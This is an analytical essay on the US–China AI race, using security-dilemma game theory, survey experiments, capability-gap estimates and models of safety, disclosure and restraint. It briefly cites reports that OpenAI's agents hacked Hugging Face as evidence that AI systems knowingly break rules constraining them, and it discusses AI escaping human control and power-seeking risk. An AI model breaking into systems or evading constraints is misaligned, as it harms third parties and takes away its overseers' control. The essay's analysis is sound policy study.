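Students playing for a few dollars may decide more like governments than one would expect. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results, each pair from one experiment run on both political elites and the public. He found that scholars exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. Governments also decide in groups, which may make signals less effective. In a large experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues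 (2025), groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when they received new information. None of these experiments can reproduce the stakes that cabinets face, or the months they have to check a first impression.

### How Americans and Chinese read each other

People who worry about spirals often advise each side to see the situation from the other's point of view. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested this advice with parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. In both countries they found the kind of thinking that produces security dilemmas, and more of it among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people supported, but often in favour of escalation.

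In the models, empathy can have this effect without any bias. A peaceful state that considers how it looks to its rival may realise that even a peaceful rival could be frightened enough to arm, and this added risk can push it over its threshold. Kertzer and colleagues offer a more psychological explanation, in which taking the rival's perspective can backfire when people feel that the rival threatens their identity or goals.

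The finding is uncertain. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reanalyses data from perspective-taking experiments in the two countries. It reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, and that nationalism was a more consistent source of hawkish views.

Other remedies have not done much better. *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) reports parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. Participants were prompted to think about things that scholars expect to calm a rivalry, including trade, nuclear weapons and the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and were reminded that the other side might be afraid too. None of this easily reduced the sense of threat. But a prompt in a questionnaire is a weak treatment, and real changes in trade or weapons might still reduce people's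 fears.

Abbe looks to culture for part of the explanation. Psychologists have found that Americans tend to attribute behaviour to a person's character, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes. An observer who ignores circumstances will underestimate b, the share of peaceful states that would build up arms in the rival's position, and so will read too much into a build-up. On this account, Americans should be more prone than Chinese to security-dilemma thinking, but Kertzer and colleagues found the opposite. Abbe also notes that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, a difference that may matter more than thinking style. She recommends that officials seek out information about a rival's views as well as trying to imagine them.

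Most recent surveys on AI do not measure beliefs about intentions. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans which country was more advanced in AI. Among men, 31% said China and 18% the United States. Among women, 41% said China and 7% the United States. A third of all respondents were not sure. These are beliefs about capabilities, like those behind the missile gap. In a RAND survey published in October 2025, a majority of Americans considered it crucial for their country to lead in AI, but someone could hold that view because they fear China or because they want to dominate it.

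China Pulse's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) reports surveys of Chinese public opinion about the United States from 2025 and January 2026. Respondents counted technological innovation, along with trade and global security, among both the greatest threats and the greatest shared interests. *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports that 60% of Americans and 61% of Chinese want to cooperate with the other country when possible and limit its influence when necessary.

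An aggressive state could accept that formula as easily as a peaceful one, since each decides for itself when limits are necessary. The Chicago Council's *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* lists further problems with polls in China: the difficulty of finding a representative sample, the closed media and possible self-censorship. To measure misread intentions over AI, researchers would have to ask people in each country what they want from the competition and what they think the other country wants, then compare the answers. Even then, they would learn about the public, while a small number of officials and company executives make most decisions about advanced AI.

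## The argument that rivalry over AI must become an arms race

Many officials and executives who make decisions about advanced AI describe the competition between the United States and China as a race. They often mean a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people. The argument that such a race is inevitable has four steps.

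1. A lead in AI is worth so much that each state would race even if the other held back.
2. Neither state can know what the other wants.
3. Neither could check a promise of restraint.
4. Therefore both will race.

The conclusion does not need both of the first two steps. If the first step is true, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing each other's aims would not stop the race. If it is false, they may be in a stag hunt, and the second step becomes important. The third step matters either way, because monitoring can help sustain restraint in both games.

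### What a lead is worth

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, defend the first step in a short passage of a long paper on the cost of checking AI's work. They measure each state's security by comparing its AI capability with its rival's:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Here ψ (psi) stands for the intensity of the rivalry. A state that slows down to make its AI safer loses security whatever its rival does. Catalini and colleagues conclude that both states will cut safety to the lowest level they can get away with.

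By this formula alone, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1. Suppose a state that holds back has a capability of 1 and a state that races has a capability of 2. With ψ at 1.5, mutual restraint is worth −0.5 to each state and mutual racing −1, so both would prefer mutual restraint. With ψ at 0.5, mutual restraint is worth 0.5 and mutual racing 1, so both would prefer to race.

The formula also leaves out the chance that a state loses control of its own AI. Catalini and colleagues argue that states discount this danger because it is in the future, while the danger of domination is immediate. But if the same system that gave a state the lead also caused the loss of control, both dangers would arrive at the same time.

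A lead may also be worth less than the first step assumes. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to escape nuclear retaliation, and Fearon doubts that AI will allow it to. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He points out that a threatened government can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. It can also choose between plans by tossing a coin, which no AI could predict, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country if missile defences become too good.

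In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, adds that leaders act on what they expect. If they feared that a rival's AI could disarm them, they might attack the rival's AI programme even if the fear was groundless. He advises a state that is ahead not to oversell what AGI could do, but notes that companies have strong incentives to oversell it to investors.

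Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the AI race has no single finish line. The United States and China are competing to build the best models, control computing power, set standards abroad and put AI into robots and factories. A lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in the others. Kahl estimates that American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%, yet the two countries' best models hardly differ for many everyday uses. He thinks the most likely result is that each country leads in different areas.

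If Kahl is right, a state gains less by racing while its rival holds back. An agreement would also be easier to keep, because a state that cheated could not get far enough ahead to escape a response. But Kahl describes the competition as of January 2026, and a sudden jump in the best models could still give one state a decisive lead.

### When winning is dangerous

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. They argue that a country racing to build it would then face three dangers. A rival might attack the project before it was finished. The country might lose control of the system. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the country's own institutions.

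They argue that the first danger is hard to avoid because a rival that can steal the research will keep up, and a rival that cannot will have a reason to attack. The third danger threatens the country, but a leader who expected to be among the few in charge might count it as a benefit.

Loss of control is the easiest of the three to add to the game. As before, mutual restraint is worth 1 and mutual racing 0. Suppose that leading alone is worth 3 if the system stays under control and −10 if it does not, and call the chance of losing control x. Then

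g = 3(1 − x) − 10x = 3 − 13x

which falls below 1 once x passes 2/13, or about 15%. The table gives the threshold of mistrust with l at 2.

| Chance of losing control (x) | Value of leading alone (g) | Game | Threshold of mistrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | Prisoner's dilemma | None, both race |
| 10% | 1.7 | Prisoner's dilemma | None, both race |
| 16% | 0.92 | Stag hunt | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.4 | Stag hunt | 0.23 |
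| 30% | −0.9 | Stag hunt | 0.49 |

Just above 15%, the outcome is probably the same even though the game has changed, because at 16% a state would hold back only if it was at least 96% sure that its rival was peaceful.

The result depends heavily on the −10 assigned to loss of control. A government that saw that outcome as the end of everything might use −100 instead, and then a 2% chance of it would be enough to make the game a stag hunt. Experts also disagree about x. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. So well-informed officials could put x on either side of 15%.

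Katzke and Futerman argue that a larger prize comes with a larger danger. If AI improves gradually, rivals can keep up or intervene, so nobody gains a decisive lead. Only very rapid improvement would produce one, and that would leave little time to work out how to control the AI. Anyone who sets the prize at 3 should therefore also set x fairly high. This makes a prisoner's dilemma less likely but does not rule it out. If a lead were worth 2 and the chance of losing control were 5%, g would be 1.4 and both states would still race.

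Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in 2024, saying that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of that lead to work on safety. On this view, x is lowest for a state that is far ahead, which makes leading alone more attractive. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not attack before the United States had finished. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to make AI safer.

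### An accident that harms both sides

The example assumes that an accident harms only the state that caused it. But a superintelligence that escaped human control could well harm both states, including one that had held back. In that case, if A holds back alone, it gets −2 when B keeps control and −10 when B does not, or −2 − 8x on average. The example also assumes that racing is safe when both states do it, but accidents could happen then too.

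The danger of mutual racing depends on whether a second project adds to the risk. If only the first system to succeed matters, the chance of disaster stays at x. If each project has its own independent chance x of going wrong, the chance of at least one disaster is higher, at 36% when x is 20%. The table gives the payoffs in both cases, with mutual restraint still worth 1.

| x | Lead alone | Hold back alone | Both race, one danger | Both race, two separate dangers |
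|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | −2.8 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| 20% | 0.4 | −3.6 | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| 30% | −0.9 | −4.4 | −3.0 | −5.1 |

With one danger, a state that expects its rival to race should always race, because holding back would leave the chance of disaster unchanged. The game is therefore a stag hunt whenever x is above about 15%. With two separate dangers, the game is a stag hunt only between about 15% and 20%. Above 20%, each state does better to hold back whatever its rival does, so mistrust of the rival's aims is no longer a reason to race.

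Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think that having a second country in the race adds to the danger. Competition leaves less time for safety research, draws money and people away from it, and makes it harder for the two countries to work on it together.

Katzke and Futerman give an example closer to the case with one danger. The United States is about to build superintelligence. It estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds and a 20% chance that China will build if it does not, and it regards a Chinese success as no better than a Chinese accident. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. The example depends on treating defeat as being as bad as human extinction, and not everyone would. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending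 humanity with the first atomic test.

Their own payoffs for the AI race give much more reason for hope. Mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. (The table in their paper matches their text only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) On the standard scale, g and l are both about 0.11, which gives a threshold of 0.89, so a state could hold back even if it thought its rival was very probably aggressive.

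But with these figures, falling behind a state with superintelligence is hardly worse than a tie, which does not fit the assumption that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. Raising l to 2 while keeping g the same lowers the threshold to 0.31.

### Both sides have to see the danger

Danger restrains a state only if the state believes the danger is real. A state that puts x at 5% thinks leading alone is worth 2.35, so it races whatever its rival does. It may not want to harm anyone, but it is as dangerous to its rival as an aggressive type.

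Mistrust therefore has to include the chance that the rival underestimates the danger. Suppose Washington puts x at 20%, which makes its threshold 0.23 in the first version of the example. It sees a 10% chance that Beijing is aggressive, and a 20% chance that Beijing, if peaceful, thinks the danger is small. Its mistrust is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28, which is above the threshold, so it races. If Washington were sure that a peaceful Beijing saw the danger, its mistrust would be only 0.1 and it could hold back.

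Two governments that both see the danger may still race if neither is sure what the other believes. The chance of losing control, x, could play the same role as the offence-defence balance in Acharya and Ramsay's model. States that put x below 15% race, and fear of them leads states with higher estimates to race too. In the first version of the example, this spread stops only where the threshold reaches one half, at an x of about 31%. Two governments that each put the danger at 25% could therefore race, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

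Real officials are unlikely to follow that chain of reasoning very far. They would also have less reason to worry about each other's estimates if both sides could see the same evidence and each knew the other had seen it. Some of that evidence is already public. Rendall and colleagues cite reports from August 2026 that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

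A government that does not recognise the danger of AI may also see little benefit in a lead. If Beijing thought that a lead was worth only 0.8 even under perfect control, it would prefer mutual restraint however small it thought the danger was. Washington would then need to know that Beijing had modest hopes for AI, rather than that Beijing feared it.

### Telling military from civilian AI

The second step of the argument is that neither state can know the other's aims. Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack had the advantage and offensive weapons looked the same as defensive ones. Battleships were recognisable as weapons, but an AI model that finds weaknesses in computer networks can help its owner repair them or break in, and a company might have built it to sell.

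Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They judge a technology by how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armies and economies depend on it. AI falls in the dead zone because its military and civilian uses look alike, and because it is so widespread that an inspector who checked them would learn secrets about much else.

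Bayes' rule suggests that a large AI programme should not alarm a rival much by itself, because nearly every peaceful state that could afford the data centres would build them for commercial reasons. If 95% would do so, seeing a rival build them raises mistrust only from 0.10 to about 0.105. But this also leaves a peaceful state with no easy way to distinguish itself from a hostile one. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to let states convert some civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months, which would make misjudging a rival more dangerous (a higher l).

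A data centre may also look more or less suspicious depending on who owns it. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that foreign governments consider how easily a state can direct its private companies and how closely its civilian and military industries work together. From the 1990s, the United States let American firms sell sensitive technology to Chinese civilian users, but not for uses that would directly strengthen China's military. As China tied its companies and military more closely together, the United States found it harder to tell civilian buyers from military ones. In October 2022, it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China.

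American officials said that the restrictions were aimed at China's military, not its economy. Some analysts did not believe them, and one industry expert said that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war. So Beijing also had to judge whether a measure Washington called defensive was meant to hold China back. Kot warns that his thesis rests on a single case. Washington might also have tightened the rules simply because China had become more powerful.

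Policy can make military and civilian technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading AI states and companies could similarly agree to use distinct hardware or safety protocols in military AI. They propose this for weapons that use AI because they think efforts to limit AI itself will fail.

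Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but they are more optimistic about limiting superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. However, a company training its next commercial model may need equally large data centres. Limiting the size of all data centres would avoid having to judge what each project was for, but both countries would lose some commercial benefits, so mutual restraint would be worth less to them. Katzke and Futerman also admit that a limit would be harder to enforce if developers could spread the work across many sites or do it with far less computing power.

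The third step, that neither side could check a promise, is too strong if it means that checks must be perfect. Suppose mistrust is 0.3 in the running example, where the threshold is 0.20. An inspection that catches only half of aggressive rivals and never accuses a peaceful one lowers mistrust to about 0.18 if it finds nothing, which is low enough for a peaceful state to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman go further and suggest that two states that knew each other to be rational might need little verification. But in a stag hunt, both states arming is an equilibrium even when there is no mistrust.

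### What Washington and Beijing have said

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan called *Winning the Race*, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Officials have not always meant a race to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that AGI is imminent a harmful distraction.

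In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would probably not have helped its rival in this way if it believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the rest.

US leaders still speak of AI as a contest to be won. In 2026, while the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. That September, amid calls to slow AI development, Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there.

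China's published plans are more modest. In 2017 it set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Its main blueprint since then, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Its main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

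Both Transformer and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They are not fully independent, because both draw on work by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Public plans are also weak evidence, since a government racing in secret might publish the same plans.

Transformer adds that a serious state-led AGI project would need central control of China's computing power, which Beijing has not imposed. That is better evidence, but it may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. Several Chinese chief executives say they want to build AGI, though they have far less money to spend than their American competitors.

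Beijing faces a similar problem in interpreting American statements, because many people who talk about a race stand to gain from it. Opponents of a Californian bill on AI safety testing warned in 2024 that it would let China take the lead. In its comments on the 2025 action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in support of every policy it proposed. A peaceful government under such lobbying might talk about winning just as an aggressive one would, so Beijing can learn little about American aims from the talk.

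American talk of a race could still lead Beijing to expect one and join it. At a conference in Shanghai shortly after the action plan came out, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. A government that had thought of AI as something like electricity may also reconsider when the American president tells it that whoever wins AI wins.

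## Not knowing how far the rival's AI has come

A government that decides to race still has to decide how careful to be, and that depends partly on how close it thinks its rival is. Most of the models so far deal with doubt about what a rival wants, which can remain even when a state knows the rival's whole arsenal. But a state can also be sure of its rival's aims and not know how far the rival has got. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb were in that position with Nazi Germany. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

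### A race in which care costs speed

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each state draws a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. If the winner's safety is 0.7, the technology works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

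A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins and the technology works, it gets 1 − η, where η (eta) is the enmity between the two. When η is 0.9, a rival's success is worth 0.1, hardly better than a disaster. Both states know η, so each knows how the other values these outcomes.

The better performer does not always win, because research depends partly on luck. A state that is ahead in performance wins with probability

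1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race (a different m from the one in Fearon's model). The more decisive the race, the more a small lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance when m is 2, a 73% chance when m is 10 and a 99% chance when m is 50.

Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, with m at 10 and η at 0.9. If one of them cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.025, and winning rather than losing is worth 0.9 times the current level of safety. But half the time it would have won anyway, and the cut then makes a disaster 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss until safety has fallen to 0.22, where both states stop cutting and the chance of a disaster is 78%.

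The table gives the chance of a disaster in other cases where both states know the gap between them. A gap of 1 is the most the weaker state could make up by abandoning safety altogether.

| Decisiveness (m) | No gap | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |
| Best performance always wins | 100% | 44% | 0% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early stages of research and to rise as a field matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it greatly increased its spending. AI is hard to place. A company's next model is usually an improved version of its last, which suggests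 high decisiveness, but nobody knows what it would take to build superintelligence.

Doubt about a rival's aims can enter this model through η. Suppose a state would be happy for a peaceful rival to win but would consider victory by an aggressive one as bad as a disaster. Its η then equals its mistrust, q. If two equally capable states share the same mistrust and m is 10, they take full care if q is 0.2 or less, but cut their safety to 0.4 if q is 0.5. So reassurance could make a race safer even without stopping it.

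The states take less care if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. If both sides' safety counts equally, the two states in the example cut their safety from 0.22 to 0.12, because each now gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. In the earlier example with two separate dangers, the extra danger gave each state a reason not to race, but here neither state can stay out.

### When disclosure makes a race safer

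The model extends an earlier one from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which the best performance always wins. Two examples from the earlier model, again with η at 0.9, show how disclosure can help or harm.

Suppose a state has a capability of 1.4 but does not know its rival's. Its best choice is to set its safety level to its capability divided by 1 + η, which is 0.74 here. If it wins, the chance of a disaster is 26%.

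- If the rival's capability is 0.3, the leader can take full care, because the rival could not overtake it even by abandoning safety. The risk falls to zero.
- If the rival's capability is 1.3, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.11. If it took any more care, the rival would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. The risk rises to 89%.

Which effect is larger on average depends on how widely capabilities vary. The table gives the average risk when the best performance always wins.

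| What each state knows | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | From 0 to 2 | From 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 65% | 30% | 8% |
| Both | 63% | 38% | 21% |

When capabilities vary widely, two states are seldom close in capability, and both are weak even less often. A state that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, so secrecy is safer in the last two columns.

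Two rival states are safest when neither knows even its own capability, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help it. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare their models every few weeks, so they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities.

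Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure is often the safer policy when luck also matters. In their main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and η is 0.9, private information is riskier when m is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that. At an m of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. As luck becomes more important, states that know they are close have less to gain by cutting corners, and they become careful faster than states that are guessing how close they are.

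Their historical cases illustrate this pattern but are weak evidence for it. They treat the missile gap as a race that secrecy made worse, and the space race as one that began when the Soviet launch of Sputnik showed the Americans how close the contest was. They also argue that South Africa avoided a race by hiding its nuclear weapons, but it is unclear which of its neighbours could have raced it.

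In the model, states can't change their budgets or choose what to reveal, as a government could, and both know how decisive the race is. The model also treats information as all or nothing, whereas governments usually have estimates.

### How far behind is China?

Several organisations have estimated the gap between American and Chinese AI. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

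The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in five fields. It placed the model about eight months behind the best American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese model, released in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

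| Source | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking skills | 4 months |
| AISI | Two leading open-weight models, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from what the testers measure. Even within hacking, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

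Developers can also prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. In CAISI's tests, it scored 90% on a public science test, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but only 44% on an unpublished programming test, against 60% for Opus. CAISI is part of the US government, which may have an interest in finding that American models are ahead. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and AISI's findings on hacking are similar.

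A third difficulty is converting a lead in score into months. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's *2026 AI Index* said that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. A small lead in score can still take months to close. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, open-weight models have been eight points and four months behind closed ones on average. But on Epoch's longer trend of 14 points a year, eight points would equal about seven months.

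In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the shock. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the United States was six to 12 months ahead.

A week later, the two governments' testers published a much less dramatic result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall, with six months as his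 best guess.

The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their outputs. If he is right, K3's scores partly reflect American research and are a poor guide to what Moonshot could do without access to American models.

### The DeepSeek shock

The first big surprise of this kind came in January 2025. On the 20th, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and made it free to download. The company had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion. President Trump described R1 as a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen compared it to Sputnik.

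R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024, which scored 136.6, and its o1 from December, which scored 142.7. scaling01 explains three ways to calculate a gap from these figures in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

| Method | R1's lag behind OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Nearest leading model below it (o1-mini) | 4 months |
| Nearest leading model above it (o1) | 1 month |
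| Straight line between the two | 3 months |

The first method overstates the gap and the second understates it. R1's score is also uncertain by about two points either way. So the people who thought China was close were right, but it had probably not drawn level. According to the Stanford report, though, R1 briefly matched the best American model in February. That September, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security.

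In the model, discovering that a rival is close should make both sides cut safety if the race is decisive. After R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would bring forward some releases, which is some sign of hurry but does not show that it tested them less carefully. R1 cannot explain Trump's decision to revoke his predecessor's main order on AI safety, because he did so on the day R1 came out, a week before the market fell. The episode is better evidence of how quickly beliefs about a rival can change than of what governments do next.

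Investors were reacting to the reported cost of DeepSeek's R1 as well as to its abilities. A cheap model meant that China might be able to keep up with fewer of the advanced chips that Washington had been trying to deny it. But the reported cost left out earlier research and failed experiments, and outsiders could test the model far more easily than they could check the company's accounts.

### What the tests miss

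All these estimates depend on models that testers can obtain, so they do not cover systems that companies have finished but not released, or that armed forces or intelligence agencies have built in secret. They also do not show how well an army has learned to use the AI it already has.

Suppose the visible American lead is seven months. If developers in both countries hold their best models back for six months, the true lead is still seven months. If only the Chinese do, it is one month, and if only the Americans do, it is 13 months. The table shows the possible consequences in the version of the model where the best performance always wins, η is 0.9 and both sides know the true lead. These depend on how much time the weaker side could save by abandoning safety, which nobody has measured.

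| True lead | Risk if abandoning safety saves 12 months | Risk if it saves 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 81% |
| 7 months | 35% | 0% |
| 13 months | 0% | 0% |

The model assumes that a project with no safety at all always ends in disaster, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the range is wide enough that a government could know the public test results perfectly and still have little idea how dangerous the race was.

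The US government can probably assess Chinese models better than the Chinese government can assess American ones. The leading Chinese developers often publish their models' parameters, so CAISI, the US agency that tests AI models, could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers. CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which shows more of what they can do. The public versions keep those safeguards on, so a Chinese tester without similar access would tend to underestimate the American models on dangerous tasks such as hacking.

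The United States could correct that impression by publishing more test results. In the model, that would be sensible if it were far ahead and dangerous if it were only just ahead in a decisive race. But if a government disclosed its capabilities only when it had a comfortable lead, its rival could infer that the gap was small whenever the disclosures stopped.

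## Signalling restraint in the competition over AI

A government that learns it is far behind in AI may fear that the leader will use its advantage to destroy it as an independent state. Patell and Guest call this "trampling", and worry that a frightened rival might attack the leader's AI programme before the programme is finished. The leader would then have a selfish reason to reassure the rival, because even winning a war could be ruinous.

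### The restraint game

Patell and Guest model this situation as a game between a leader and a rival. Only the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. A restrained leader gains nothing by dominating the rival.

1. The leader sends a signal, either by spending money or by accepting a penalty that it will pay if it dominates the rival.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack.
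3. If the rival does not attack, the leader obtains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it.

Suppose each side loses 10 in a war, the rival loses 100 if the leader dominates it, and an aggressive leader gains 50 by doing so. If the leader does not use its advantage, both get 0. The table gives the leader's payoff when the rival does not attack.

| Signal | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader |
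|---|---|---|
| Spends 8 | −8 | 42, by dominating |
| Spends 20 | −20 | 30, by dominating |
| Accepts a penalty of 30 | 0 | 20, by dominating |
| Accepts a penalty of 60 | 0 | 0, by refraining |

As in the reassurance game, a sunk cost cannot show that the leader is restrained. A restrained leader would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid a war, and an aggressive one would accept up to 60, because it would also get to dominate its rival. Spending 20 would therefore look worse than spending nothing, since only an aggressive leader would find it worthwhile. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, because the leader bears the same cost whether or not it dominates the rival.

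Tying hands works if the penalty for dominating is at least as large as the gain, which is 50 here. A reducible cost also works if the leader hands over something worth at least 50 in advance and gets it back only by refraining. Both types of leader accept the arrangement because the rival would otherwise attack. The rival is safe whatever the leader's aims are, though it learns nothing about them.

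In Kydd's reassurance game, a gesture reveals a state's type because an aggressor would lose too much by holding back in the first round. In the restraint game, the leader has nothing to exploit until it gains its advantage, so an aggressive leader loses nothing by waiting. It also has more reason to hide its aims, because it faces war, and not just an arms race, if the rival recognises it as aggressive.

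Patell and Guest find one case in which the two types would act differently. An aggressive leader might consider leaving its advantage unused at least as bad as war, perhaps because the rival could catch up. If so, and if the penalty were at least 60, it would fight now rather than accept the penalty, while a restrained leader would still accept it.

### When the leader's aims change

Patell and Guest argue that a signal may stop working if the leader's aims can change, perhaps because domination has become achievable. They calculate that the rival will attack despite the signal if the chance of such a change exceeds the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. In the example, this threshold is 10%.

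The calculation leaves out the penalty. In the paper's own game, tying hands works only if the penalty is large enough to restrain a leader that was aggressive all along. A penalty that large would also restrain a leader that became aggressive later. With a gain of 50 and a penalty of 60, the rival would be safe even if it knew that the leader's aims would change.

A change of aims matters if it makes the gain larger than the penalty. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the next leader will value domination at 80. A penalty of 60 would not stop that leader, so the rival would attack now. A penalty of 80 would prevent this. Patell and Guest mention the possibility of modelling changing incentives directly, and such a model could support their concern.

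The penalty may also shrink. If it consists of a damaged reputation, a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation may hardly notice it.

### How much fear starts a war

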